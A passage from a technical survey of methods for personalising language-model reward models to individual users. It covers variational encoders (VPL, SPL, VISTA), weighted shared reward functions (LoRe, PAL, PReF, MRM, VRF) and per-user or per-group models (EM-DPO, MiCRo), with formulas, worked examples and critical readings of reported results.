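Kim and Kim turn their test into a training method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL). In each training step the encoder processes the user's pairs twice, once as recorded and once with the replies swapped. A new term in the loss compares the two outputs:

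½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first part equals 1 if both means point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The second part keeps the two variances alike, and η, which they set to 0.1, makes it count for less.

SPL also gives the posterior a more flexible shape. A Gaussian has a single peak, which may be too simple for a population with several distinct types. SPL passes the draw from the Gaussian through an inverse autoregressive flow, a series of steps that each shift and stretch it. To guide these steps, the encoder outputs an extra vector, c for the original pairs and c_swap for the same pairs with their replies swapped. SPL sets the shift using (c − c_swap)/2, which changes sign when the replies are swapped, and the stretch using (c + c_swap)/2,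 which stays the same. Two steps worked better than one or four.

The last change is in the scorer. VPL joins z to the reply's vector, whereas SPL uses z to rescale and shift each coordinate of that vector, so z affects how each feature of the reply counts.

The table gives Kim and Kim's results on UltraFeedback-P with β set to 0.000003. "Active units" is the share of z's coordinates whose posterior mean varies noticeably between users.

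| Model and number of user types | Shared model accuracy | VPL accuracy | SPL accuracy | VPL active units | SPL active units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, two types | 62.25% | 62.37% | 63.28% | 88% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, four types | 57.07% | 57.03% | 61.56% | 0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two types | 62.59% | 62.66% | 63.71% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four types | 57.40% | 57.14% | 62.21% | 0% | 96% |

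With four types, VPL collapsed completely and SPL gained between four and five points. With two types, SPL gained only about one point, and VPL only matched the shared model even though around 90% of its units were active. VPL's encoder distinguished users but its scorer did not benefit, so a high count of active units doesn't prove that personalisation works.

These figures aren't comparable with those from 2024. The shared model's 62% is well above the 50% ceiling of the original two-user dataset, so the two versions must contain different pairs.

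The flow seems to be the most important part of SPL, although it uses the swapped pairs too. With the 8B model and four types, removing the swap term from the loss while keeping the flow and the new scorer lowered the score only from 62.21% to 62.08%. With the 3B model, removing it lowered the score by three points. Used alone on the 8B model, the swap term didn't prevent collapse. The new scorer helped when Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the labels. With the 3B model, SPL scored 61.41% with the new scorer and 58.08% without it.

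SPL used slightly more GPU time than VPL on the 3B model, at 13.6 hours against 13.4. A bigger limitation is that SPL helps little when each user gives only a few answers. With two to four pairs per user, its accuracy was 58.12%, against 56.94% for the shared model. All the users in these tests were simulated.

### Survey answers from real people

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to real people, using 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey who had each answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and science. Its encoder estimates z, which has only 32 coordinates, from the statements a person agreed with. It uses Kim and Kim's swap term to counter collapse. After the encoder estimates z, 100 steps of gradient descent adjust the estimate to the person's own answers, which makes *VISTA* slower than VPL. Another network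 converts z into a vector that shifts the internal activations of a frozen Llama 3 8B, so that its answers move towards the user's.

Xu and colleagues also choose each question based on the answers so far. VPL selects questions that are informative about z, but some of the information in z may not affect any prediction. *VISTA* instead selects the question whose answer would be most informative about the person's answers to a set of target questions. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to provide less than a fixed fraction of the information expected from the first.

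On the World Values Survey, the method stopped asking questions after about 8 of 131 on average, and kept 93.5% of the accuracy gain that a person's full set of answers would give. The first question alone gave 43.5% of the gain. On PrimeX, a smaller American survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, it stopped after a quarter of the 33 available questions and kept only 62.5% of the gain. Eight questions are enough only where answers to different questions are closely related, and a developer can't assume this holds for preferences between replies.

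### When to use it, and what to watch for

VPL suits a service that already has many users, keeps gaining new ones, and can get them to answer a short questionnaire. It is a poor choice when few people in the training data resemble the new users. When a user has hundreds of recorded choices, fitting parameters for that user directly is likely to work better than compressing those choices through the encoder.

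The main symptom of trouble is an accuracy no better than that of a global reward model trained on the same pairs. It can even be worse, as it was on all three datasets in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. Equal accuracy doesn't always mean collapse, because the users may simply agree. When Poddar and colleagues trained both models on the choices of a single simulated user, VPL scored 77.16% and the global model 77.04%, as expected with only one user. The variance measure of Shirali and colleagues, J − p², can help distinguish collapse from agreement. If it is clearly above zero and VPL still only matches the global model, something is wrong with z.

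Two tests then help to find the fault. The first is Kim and Kim's swap of the replies. If it leaves the posterior unchanged, the encoder has collapsed, and SPL's changes or a smaller β may help. The second test, which Xu and colleagues use as a control, is to give the scorer a different person's z. On the World Values Survey this lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, so z held information about the individual. If the swap changes the posterior but another person's z predicts just as well, the scorer isn't using z, and the developer should change how z enters the score.

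On PrimeX, Xu and colleagues' method improved overall accuracy but lowered it by 3.7 points on questions where the user held the majority view. Developers should therefore measure accuracy separately for choices that agree with the majority and choices that don't, because an average can hide such losses.

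## Give each user weights over shared reward functions

When a user has made more than a handful of choices, a developer can fit that user's parameters to those choices directly, without an encoder. With too many parameters, the model will fit the known choices perfectly but predict new ones badly. LoRe limits the number by treating every user's reward as a weighted sum of the same small set of reward functions, so each user needs only one weight per function.

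### From a table of rewards to LoRe

Bose and colleagues take the low-rank factorisation P = WR from collaborative ranking, which infers a person's whole ranking of items from a few comparisons. P contains each user's reward for each item, W contains B weights for each user, and R contains B scores for each item, which are shared across users.

The data contain users' choices but not the rewards behind them. The Bradley–Terry model links the two by assuming that user i prefers item c to item r with probability σ(P_ic − P_ir).

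An item here is a prompt together with a reply, and LoRe uses the function R(x, y) in place of the matrix. User i's reward is then

r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y)

R can be a single linear layer on top of a frozen reward model, a small network in the same place, or a network that also fine-tunes the layers below. Bose and colleagues use the linear layer in their experiments. Training finds R and all the weights together by minimising

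sum over seen users i of (1/n_i) · sum over i's pairs of ln(1 + exp(−w_i · [R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)]))

where n_i is the number of pairs from user i. Each user's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Because of the division by n_i, someone with 400 pairs counts no more than someone with four.

Suppose one shared reward function scores reply A 1.5 points higher than reply B, and a second scores A 1.5 points lower. For a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the weighted difference is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9, which means a 71% chance of preferring A. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the difference is −0.9 and the chance is 29%.

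For a new user, LoRe freezes R and minimises the loss over that user's weights alone. The problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. In the example, weights of (w, 1 − w) give a score difference of 3w − 1.5. If the new user sees four pairs like this one and picks the A-like reply in three of them, the best fit is w ≈ 0.87, which predicts a 75% chance of picking A. If the user picks it all four times, w reaches its limit of 1 and LoRe predicts 82%, which further choices of the same kind can't raise.

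A developer has to choose B. Bose and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50 and kept the one that best predicted held-out choices. By their formulas, LoRe with eight functions has fewer trainable parameters than their version of VPL until there are about 290,000 users. In their tests, LoRe beat the global reward model on all three datasets. In two later papers, *One Adapts to Any* and *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, LoRe did better than the global model on Reddit TL;DR but worse on PRISM.

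Bose and colleagues also describe a version without a reward model. It trains B policies, one for each shared reward function, using a DPO-style loss that combines their log-probabilities with the user's weights. Because the weights add up to 1, the reference model cancels out, and the best policy for a user is a weighted geometric mean of the B policies. They give the loss but test only the reward models.

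Several other methods keep the weighted sum but change how the system finds the weights and reward functions. *One Adapts to Any* introduces Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* introduces Variational Reward Factorization (VRF).

| Method | Permitted weights | Training of the shared functions | Source of a new user's weights |
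| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRe | Non-negative, adding up to 1 | Together with the weights | Gradient descent on the user's pairs |
| LoRe-Alt | As in LoRe | In turn with the weights | As in LoRe |
| PAL | As in LoRe | Together with the weights | As in LoRe |
| PReF | Any numbers, with a penalty on large ones | From a factorised table of choices, then together with the weights | Logistic regression on answers to selected questions |
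| MRM | Any numbers | Through simulated adaptation to each user | One or a few gradient steps from a learned starting point |
| VRF | Non-negative, adding up to 1 | Together with an encoder | One pass through the encoder |

### Updating the two parts in turn

In LoRe's loss, the weights multiply the shared scores, so the best weights and the best shared functions depend on each other. This makes the joint problem non-convex, even though each half is convex when the other is fixed and R is a linear layer. LoRe updates both halves at once. LoRe-Alt, a variant in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, alternates between gradient steps on the shared functions and on the weights. Alternating can still end in a poor solution, because each half may be the best match for the other while a different combination would do better.

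The change greatly improved accuracy on Pref-LaMP, a dataset in which the chosen reply is the title that researchers gave their own paper and the rejected reply is the title of a similar paper. LoRe's ranking accuracy for new users was 66%, with a standard deviation of eight points between runs. LoRe-Alt scored 85%, with a standard deviation of half a point. But the global reward model also scored 85%, so alternating may have produced better shared functions without adding any useful personalisation. On PRISM, LoRe-Alt scored about four points above LoRe and about four points below the global model.

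### PAL's ideal points as weighted sums

PAL looks different from LoRe because it describes a user by an ideal point. In PAL-A, the version that measures distance, a user's score for a reply is

r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖², where a_i = w_i1 · p_1 + … + w_iK · p_K

The p's are the shared prototypes, and f maps into the space where PAL-A measures distance. Chen and colleagues show that when f is linear, the difference between two scores is linear in the user's weights. This version of PAL-A is therefore another special case of LoRe. Because the weights add up to 1, a reply's squared distance from the user's ideal point equals the weighted average of its squared distances from the prototypes, minus an amount that is the same for every reply and so cancels when the system compares two replies. Each shared reward function therefore measures a reply's closeness to one prototype.

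For example, if two prototypes are at 0 and 10 on a line, a user with weights (0.8, 0.2) has an ideal point at 2. Replies at 1 and 5 have squared distances of 1 and 9 from that point, a difference of 8. Their weighted average squared distances from the two prototypes are 17 and 25, which also differ by 8.

PAL-A fits LoRe's formula unless f is nonlinear, as it is in the networks Chen and colleagues train on real data. PAL-B always fits it, with K shared scores that are each the inner product of a vector for the reply and a vector computed from the prompt. PAL-B encodes the prompt and the reply separately, whereas LoRe's shared functions can process them together and so capture details of how a reply answers its prompt.

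Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for new users when f is linear. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess loss is at most

√((D² + D·K²) / N) + √(K / m)

for embeddings of D numbers, N training users and m choices from the new user. The second term is encouraging, because a new user needs a number of choices in proportion to K and not to D. The first is less so. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers, N would have to be well above a million before the bound said anything useful. No public dataset is that large, so the guarantee shows how the data requirements grow but can't tell a developer how many users to recruit.

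In practice PAL can work with far fewer. Chen and colleagues tested it on Li and colleagues' summary-length version of Reddit TL;DR. After ten choices from each unseen user, PAL-B correctly predicted 91.6% of these users' choices, while ordinary DPO predicted 55.4%. They gave PAL-B two prototypes, which suits this dataset because its users prefer either longer or shorter summaries.

Chen and colleagues also suggest using the average weights of the seen users for a new user who has not yet made any choices.

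### PReF: negative weights and selected questions

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which lets the weights take any value. A negative weight means the user prefers replies that score low on that function. Making all of a user's weights larger makes their predicted choices more consistent. LoRe fixes the total weight, so it can't represent two users who have the same tastes but follow them more or less reliably.

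If a user picks the A-like reply in all four pairs of the earlier example, unconstrained weights would grow without bound in size. PReF prevents this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With a penalty of half that sum, the fitted weights are (0.68, −0.68) and the predicted chance of A is 89%.

Training begins with a table of choices that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first reply and 0 if the user preferred the second.

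1. A singular value decomposition finds the product of two narrow matrices that comes closest to this table. One matrix gives every user some starting weights, and the other gives every pair its starting scores.
2. A network learns to reproduce the pairs' scores from the text, so that it can score new replies too.
3. Gradient descent then improves the network and the weights together on the Bradley–Terry loss, with the penalty on large weights.

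The decomposition treats each 0 or 1 as a noisy measurement of a probability. This is crude, but it gives the last step a sensible starting point. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random weights instead, results varied much more between runs, especially for new users. Removing the penalty also made the results less stable.

For a new user, the shared functions are fixed and finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression. PReF picks the questions one at a time. It keeps a matrix H that records how much the answers so far reveal about each direction in the space of weights:

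H = sum over past questions of p(1 − p) · φφᵀ + βI

Here φ is the list of differences between the two replies' shared scores, p is the predicted chance that the user prefers the first reply, β is the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a possible question is √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), and PReF asks the question with the largest uncertainty. It can also generate the replies for a question by steering the language model towards two that differ in the most uncertain direction.

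Suppose β is 1 and a user has answered one question with score differences of (1.5, −1.5). The uncertainty is now 1.56 for another question with the same differences and 2.12 for a question with differences of (1.5, 1.5), so PReF would select the latter. LoRe would learn nothing from that question, because every permitted setting of its weights gives the same prediction.

On the PRISM-based data, 15 selected questions gave PReF the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

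### How much PReF gained

PReF's table requires several people to judge the same pair of replies, and few datasets have that. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore simulated most of their users. In the Attributes dataset, GPT-4o simulates 84 users who each have two traits, such as liking concise or humorous replies. All of them judge the same 100 pairs. For PRISM, they kept the real participants' profiles and had GPT-4o predict what each person would choose, with 50 simulated judgements for every pair.

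With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF's area under the ROC curve (a measure of ranking quality that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect) was 10% to 15% higher than that of standard RLHF, in which one reward model serves everybody. A language model also judged replies produced using each method's rewards against the original model's replies. PReF's win rate was about 10% higher than that of standard RLHF on PRISM and more than 25% higher on Attributes.

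On Attributes, PReF also improved more than VPL and PAL as the answers accumulated:

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

(These are win rates according to the caption, but areas under the curve according to the text.) VPL did as well with five answers but stopped improving after ten. We would expect this if an encoder guesses well from little data, while fitted weights match the individual's preferences more closely as answers accumulate.

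PReF also beat instructions that users had written. PRISM's participants each wrote a system prompt describing how they wanted a model to behave. Replies generated with these prompts won 61.9% of comparisons with unpersonalised replies, while PReF's replies won 76.7% with five answers per user and 80.2% with ten. GPT-4o simulated the users' choices from profiles that included those same prompts, so the results measure how well PReF fits GPT-4o's simulation of each person, not how well it serves the real participants.

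A study with real people gives some evidence on that. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in technical fields at Harvard and MIT, and showed them two replies to each of 30 prompts. (The breakdown of results covers 25 people.) PReF used each person's first 15 choices to learn their weights over shared functions from the simulated Attributes users. The other 15 comparisons were between a GPT-4o reply and a personalised revision of it. The personalised reply won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

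The whole interval is above 50%, so people preferred the revised replies on average. It is less clear how much of this is due to personalisation, because the system rewrote GPT-4o's answer in many random styles and kept the version that scored best under the user's weights. Some people may have liked the rewritten replies more regardless of whose weights were used. A fairer comparison would have been with a rewrite picked from the same pool by a global reward model. Some people chose the personalised reply almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

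The learned functions made some sense to a human reader. GPT-4 labelled the main directions of variation in their scores, using examples from each end. Its labels included informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate, which were among the simulated users' traits. Training doesn't guarantee such a match, though, because the shared functions can be mixed together and the users' weights adjusted to keep every prediction the same. A single function may therefore have no simple meaning.

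### Learning where to start

The average weights of the seen users are a reasonable starting point for a new user, but they may not be the best one to adapt from. MRM learns its starting weights, w₀, by practising on the training users. It splits each user's pairs into a small support set and a larger query set, and then repeats two steps:

w_i = w₀ − α · (gradient of the loss on user i's support set)

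w₀ and the shared functions change so as to reduce the loss of w_i on user i's query set

This is model-agnostic meta-learning, a general method for training a model to adapt quickly. The second step evaluates the starting weights by how well they work after adaptation. In the earlier example, starting weights of (0.5, 0.5) give A and B equal chances. If a new user picks A and the step size α is 0.2, the weights move to (0.65, 0.35) and the predicted chance of A rises to 61%. MRM limits the weights only by taking a small number of steps. It doesn't force them to be positive or to add up to 1.

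MRM also gives more importance in training to users whose preferences it still predicts badly after adaptation. It multiplies each user's query loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where the threshold τ is set so that a chosen share of users have losses above it, and γ controls how sharply the multiplier changes around τ. With γ at 0.5 and τ at 0.7, a user with a loss of 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.60 and one with a loss of 0.5 gets 0.40. A high loss may come from unusual tastes or from careless answers, and the multiplier is the same in either case. That may be why training that put nearly all the weight on the users with the highest losses gave poor results even for those users.

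*One Adapts to Any* reports that MRM improves on the best earlier method by 1.1% to 2.1% in relative terms. The gains come partly from the newer pretrained reward model that MRM uses, Skywork-Reward V2, since most of the competing methods used V1.

| Dataset | Global reward model | Best earlier personalised method | MRM with V1 | MRM with V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
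| Reddit TL;DR, 100 pairs per seen user | 67.8% | 68.3% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen user | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

With the same pretrained model, the gain is 0.5 to 0.7 points. Most of MRM's improvement on the weighted sum comes from its learned starting point. Without it, accuracy for PRISM's seen users fell from 64.8% to 63.1%, below the global model's accuracy. Removing the emphasis on hard-to-fit users lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

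It isn't clear how much of the remaining gain comes from adapting to individuals. In the PRISM experiments, MRM adapted each user's weights with one step at a learning rate of 0.001. MRM uses the Adam optimiser, whose first step at that rate moves each weight by about 0.001, so the personal weights matter only if the shared functions produce very large scores. None of the three ablations tests giving everybody w₀ and skipping the adaptation. That comparison would be a useful first test for a developer trying MRM.

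The results for the worst-served users also need careful interpretation, because a user with few test pairs can score below 50% by chance. On PRISM, MRM's average accuracy for the worst 10% of unseen users was 37.9%, compared with 36.1% without the learned starting point. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had nine test pairs, the worst 10% would average about 37%.

### Adding uncertainty about the user

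LoRe and PReF fit one set of weights to each user, whether the user has made three choices or 300. Like VPL, VRF represents each user as a probability distribution, which it then converts into weights over shared reward functions.

VRF's encoder maps each of the user's preference pairs separately to a Gaussian, whose variance represents uncertainty. VRF multiplies these Gaussians together, which gives pairs with lower variance more influence. If one pair has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 3 and variance 4, the combined Gaussian has mean 1.4 and variance 0.8.

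Every shared reward function has a Gaussian of its own in the same space. VRF measures how far the user's Gaussian is from each of them with the squared Wasserstein distance, which here adds up the squared differences between the means and between the standard deviations, averaged over coordinates. The closer the function, the larger its weight:

w_k = exp(−distance_k / τ) / (sum of the same expression over all functions)

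If τ is 1 and the distances are 0.2 and 1.6, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A new user gets weights from one pass through the encoder, which takes 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed the pairs.

VRF also changes the training loss. If the functions that matter to a user disagree about a pair, it makes the prediction less confident. Let μ be the weighted average of the functions' score differences and s² their weighted variance. The predicted chance of the recorded choice is then

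σ( μ / √(1 + π·s²/8) )

In the running example, weights of (0.8, 0.2) on differences of (1.5, −1.5) give μ = 0.9 and s² = 1.44, so the prediction drops from 71% to 67%. As s² grows, the pair has less effect on training. Since s² depends only on the weights and the scores, the method treats a user who consistently wants a mixture of two qualities the same as one whose tastes are unclear.

VRF has a similar weakness in how it combines a user's pairs. It multiplies their Gaussians, which always reduces the variance, even when the means conflict. Two pairs with means of 1 and −1 and variances of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5, the same as if both means were 1. So the combined variance shrinks as choices accumulate, and VRF has no direct way to widen it when they contradict each other. The encoder can only give a wide variance to pairs that look uninformative on their own.

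VRF's gains are still larger than MRM's. Averaged over seen and unseen users, VRF scored 95.3% on the most diverse PersonalLLM users, and the global reward model scored 90.4%. This was the largest gain, and it came from simulated users who nearly fall into ten groups. The gains were about two points on the two datasets of real choices, with VRF scoring 62.9% against 60.9% on Reddit TL;DR, with 150 pairs per seen user, and 61.8% against 60.1% on PRISM. These gains depend on the details of training. When *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* replaced the modified loss with the ordinary one, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the global model. Removing the term that keeps the shared functions' Gaussians apart had the same effect.

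### When a few shared functions are not enough

A weighted sum can't represent a taste that none of the shared functions measures. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest this is one reason some of their volunteers were close to indifferent, since the functions were learned from simulated users who varied in only seven attributes. Collecting more choices from such a user won't help, because no weights fit their taste. The sign of this problem is that the user's choices are consistent with each other but the accuracy of predicting them stops improving early. The remedy is to retrain the shared functions on data that includes similar people.

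Weights that can't be negative make this problem worse. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, PAL doesn't generalise to users who fall outside the region spanned by its prototypes. LoRe has the same limit. The constraint does little harm among the training users. If their tastes vary in two dimensions, three functions can form a triangle large enough to contain them all, so one extra function makes up for the missing negative weights. But nothing in training makes the triangle larger than those users require, and a new user with tastes too extreme to fit inside it gets the weights of the nearest point on its edge.

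Allowing negative weights removes the edge but makes it easier to misjudge a user from a few choices. In the VRF experiments on the most diverse PersonalLLM users, PReF correctly predicted 94.4% of choices for seen users but only 81.1% for unseen users, who had each supplied nine pairs. LoRe scored 89.4% and 88.6%. The two methods differ in other ways too, but these results suggest using constrained weights when new users supply few choices, and free weights with a penalty when they supply dozens.

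The shared functions may be impossible to learn if users' judgements don't overlap. Suppose Ann judges only pairs about cooking and always picks the longer reply, while Bob judges only pairs about law and always picks the shorter. They may have opposite tastes, or everyone may want long recipes and short legal answers. Their choices occupy different columns in PReF's table, so the decomposition can't distinguish between these explanations. PRISM has this problem because its participants held separate conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to simulate judgements for it. LoRe can train on PRISM's original judgements because its frozen embeddings give similar replies similar numbers even when the prompts differ. This helps only if different people have judged pairs that are similar in the relevant way. Developers collecting new data can avoid the problem by showing some of the same pairs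 to many people.

The best number of shared functions depends on the method and the labels as well as on the people. On PRISM with simulated choices, PReF gained little beyond six functions. With the participants' real choices, MRM gained nothing beyond two, and VRF did best with twelve. A developer should therefore choose the number by testing on users whose data wasn't used to train the shared functions. If accuracy for those users is no better with several functions than with one, the weights don't help, and the global reward model is the simpler choice.

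## Fit a separate model for each user or each group

A separate model for each person can capture tastes that a set of shared reward functions can't measure, but it has only that person's choices to learn from.

### One model per user

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* tests two baselines of this kind, MPU and MPU-Avg, and describes them only as per-user MLPs. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network, which here turns a language model's internal representation of a reply into a score. Each user has a separate network, but all users share the underlying language model, which has add-on matrices trained on everyone's pairs. MPU therefore still learns from other users which features of a reply help to predict choices.

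The paper doesn't specify what MPU-Avg averages, or how either method treats a new user. Its general procedure sets aside some of each new user's pairs for adaptation (about 15 on PRISM and 100 on Reddit TL;DR), so MPU may train a new network on those. "Avg" could mean averaging the training users' networks, which would give new users a starting point before they make any choices. It could also mean averaging the scores of all the tokens in a reply, as another baseline in the paper does. Unless we know which is meant, we can't tell from MPU-Avg's results whether an average of other people's networks is a good starting point.

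In PReF's stricter "Model per User" baseline, Shenfeld and colleagues start from the same pretrained language model for everyone, then train a reward model on one user's answers alone. Freezing the language model and training only a linear layer on top worked best with 5 to 40 answers, while training the whole model at a very low learning rate worked best with 100 or more. The baseline performed poorly throughout the 5 to 40 range and needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full accuracy, about 25 times as many as PReF needed for the same result.

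### Why four choices can't fix 4,096 numbers

The 643 seen users in the PRISM split that Bose and colleagues use have an average of 3.84 training pairs each, or about 2,470 in all. The table compares this with the number of parameters each approach has to fit when a reply has 4,096 features.

| | A linear scorer for each user | Ten shared linear reward functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared numbers | 0 | 40,960 |
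| Numbers per user | 4,096 | 10 |
| Total for 643 users | 2,633,728 | 47,390 |
| Numbers to fit per preference pair | 1,067 | 19 |

Even the shared version has far more parameters than pairs, so it relies heavily on good pretrained features. But a new user's four choices have to determine only ten parameters.

A separate scorer can fit a user's four choices perfectly, even if the user picked at random, as long as the four vectors of feature differences between the replies are linearly independent. The same is true for up to 4,096 linearly independent comparisons.

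Predictions for new pairs are poor because gradient descent with weights that start at zero changes them only along the differences between the replies in each training pair. If two new replies differ in an unrelated way, their scores stay equal and the prediction is 50%.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that a user's weights have a unique solution once the comparisons vary along every feature, which takes at least as many comparisons as features. The result also assumes that the probability of each choice is known, whereas a dataset usually records only one pick per comparison. In practice fewer comparisons can be enough, probably because replies differ mostly in a few common ways, such as length.

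Separate models become reasonable at about 500 comparisons per user. This estimate is from PReF's simulated users, and real people are likely to need more because they answer less consistently. Few people will ever compare that many replies. Reddit TL;DR's annotators did, with about 2,100 pairs per training user in the experiments that included MPU, but PRISM's participants had only about 22. Barreto and colleagues used only a few dozen pairs to adapt a weighted sum of shared features to a new user.

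### Guess the groups, refit the models, repeat

Grouping users is a compromise. If 643 users fall into four equal groups, each model can learn from about 160 people. The difficulty is that a developer can't sort users without knowing what each group wants, and can't learn what each group wants without sorting the users. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method, alternates between the two tasks. Chidambaram and colleagues use it to train policies, and call the result EM-DPO:

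1. Make K copies of the fine-tuned language model and sort the users roughly into K groups.
2. For each user, work out how probable each policy makes that user's recorded choices, using DPO's implied scores.
3. Turn these probabilities into membership weights that add up to 1.
4. Retrain each policy with DPO on everybody's pairs, counting each pair in proportion to its user's weight for that group.
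5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

User u's weight for group k is

γ_uk = η_k · (product of P_k over u's choices) / (sum of the same expression over all groups)

where P_k is the probability that policy k gives to a choice, and η_k is the group's share of users, which EM resets in each round to the average of the membership weights.

For example, suppose a user has made three choices. Policy 1 gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and policy 2 gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.336 and 0.072. If the groups are equally large, the user's weights are 0.82 and 0.18. The last choice doesn't affect the weights, because both policies give it the same probability.

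The rough sorting in step 1 is essential. If all the copies were identical and the groups had equal shares, every user would have the same weight for every group, so the copies would get the same training and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues start from K-means, a simple clustering method, and acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) proves that a related algorithm, which infers a group for each pair instead of each user, converges under certain smoothness conditions, though not necessarily to the best grouping.

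A developer can place a new user without retraining by computing the membership weights, which requires running all K policies on the user's pairs. For people who have made no choices, Chidambaram and colleagues train a single policy that keeps the largest regret of any group low. Regret is the reward a group loses by getting this policy instead of its own. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its regret unchanged, so this rule avoids Shirali and colleagues' objection to maximising the lowest reward. The rule still depends on how widely each group's scores are spread. On simulated answers to opinion polls in four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for plain DPO. On simulated personalities, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14.

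### What a single choice can't reveal

EM can't find groups of users if the data would look the same without them. Suppose half of all users score three replies at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. If each user compares just two of the replies, every pair splits 50/50, as it would if all users were indifferent between the replies. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this problem remains no matter how many users take part.

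Asking each user to pick the best of three replies makes it possible to tell disagreement from noise without repeated choices by the same person. In the example, the middle reply wins 12% of the time and the others 44% each, whereas indifferent users would pick each reply a third of the time. The proof comes from econometrics and assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the replies vary enough, and that users follow the Bradley–Terry rule extended to three options. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how people may seem to disagree only because they had to choose between replies they considered equal.

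Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. When users chose from three replies instead of two, EM-DPO's accuracy for the opposite types rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. When the true types were known during training, the policies reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third type, plain DPO did better than EM-DPO with either two or three replies.

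The evaluation also favours EM-DPO by using whichever policy suits each type best. The scores show that the collection contains a suitable policy, but not that a system could find it for a person who has made one choice.

On the opinion data, each simulated user answered 32 questions, which gave much more evidence about each one. EM-DPO's accuracy still averaged only 73.5% across the four countries, against 73.0% for plain DPO. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain, the smallest group with 15% of users, but fell from 73.2% to 71.5% for Indonesia.

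### MiCRo: groups that depend on the request

Shen and colleagues built MiCRo in response to their proof that a single Bradley–Terry model can't fit a mixture of groups. MiCRo doesn't train K language models. It places K linear scoring layers, called heads, on top of one frozen reward model. A small network called the router takes the prompt and outputs a weight f_k for each head. The first stage of training minimises

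−ln( sum over k of f_k · σ( r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected) ) ) + 0.5 · (sum over k of f_k · ln f_k)

The added term is lowest when all the heads have equal weight. Without it, a head that happened to fit slightly better early on would get more weight and therefore more training, and could end up dominating.

The heads learned opposing preferences without labels for those preferences. Shen and colleagues tested them on RPR, a dataset that records which of two replies is better on each of nine qualities. One head ranked 100% of the clarity pairs correctly, but only 28% of the linguistic creativity pairs. Another ranked 28% of the clarity pairs and 95% of the creativity pairs correctly.

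The second stage trains the router to choose heads from a description of what the user wants, such as "easy-to-follow instructions", placed in the prompt. It needs about 50 examples per quality. For each example, a method called Hedge computes target weights by multiplying each head's current weight by exp(−loss/τ), where the loss is low if the head makes the recorded choice probable. The router then learns to reproduce these targets. At τ = 1, two equally weighted heads that give the choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would get targets of 0.67 and 0.33. But Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or less, which gives practically all the weight to the better head, so the router in effect learns to pick one head for each description.

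| Training data | Test data | One head | Heads with fixed weights | MiCRo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The gain of 16 points on RPR depends heavily on the training data, from which Shen and colleagues had removed pairs in which one response was better on every quality. A single head trained on preference-700K, a large general collection, came within about a point of MiCRo. The "unseen users" that Shen and colleagues test in the last two rows are descriptions of qualities, not people. The single head was not trained on those descriptions, so part of MiCRo's advantage may come from the extra information.

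A few choices can be more informative than a description. When Shen and colleagues weighted the same heads using 16 labelled pairs for each quality, accuracy on RPR rose from 82.2% to 89.7%.

### CoPL: learn from people with similar choices

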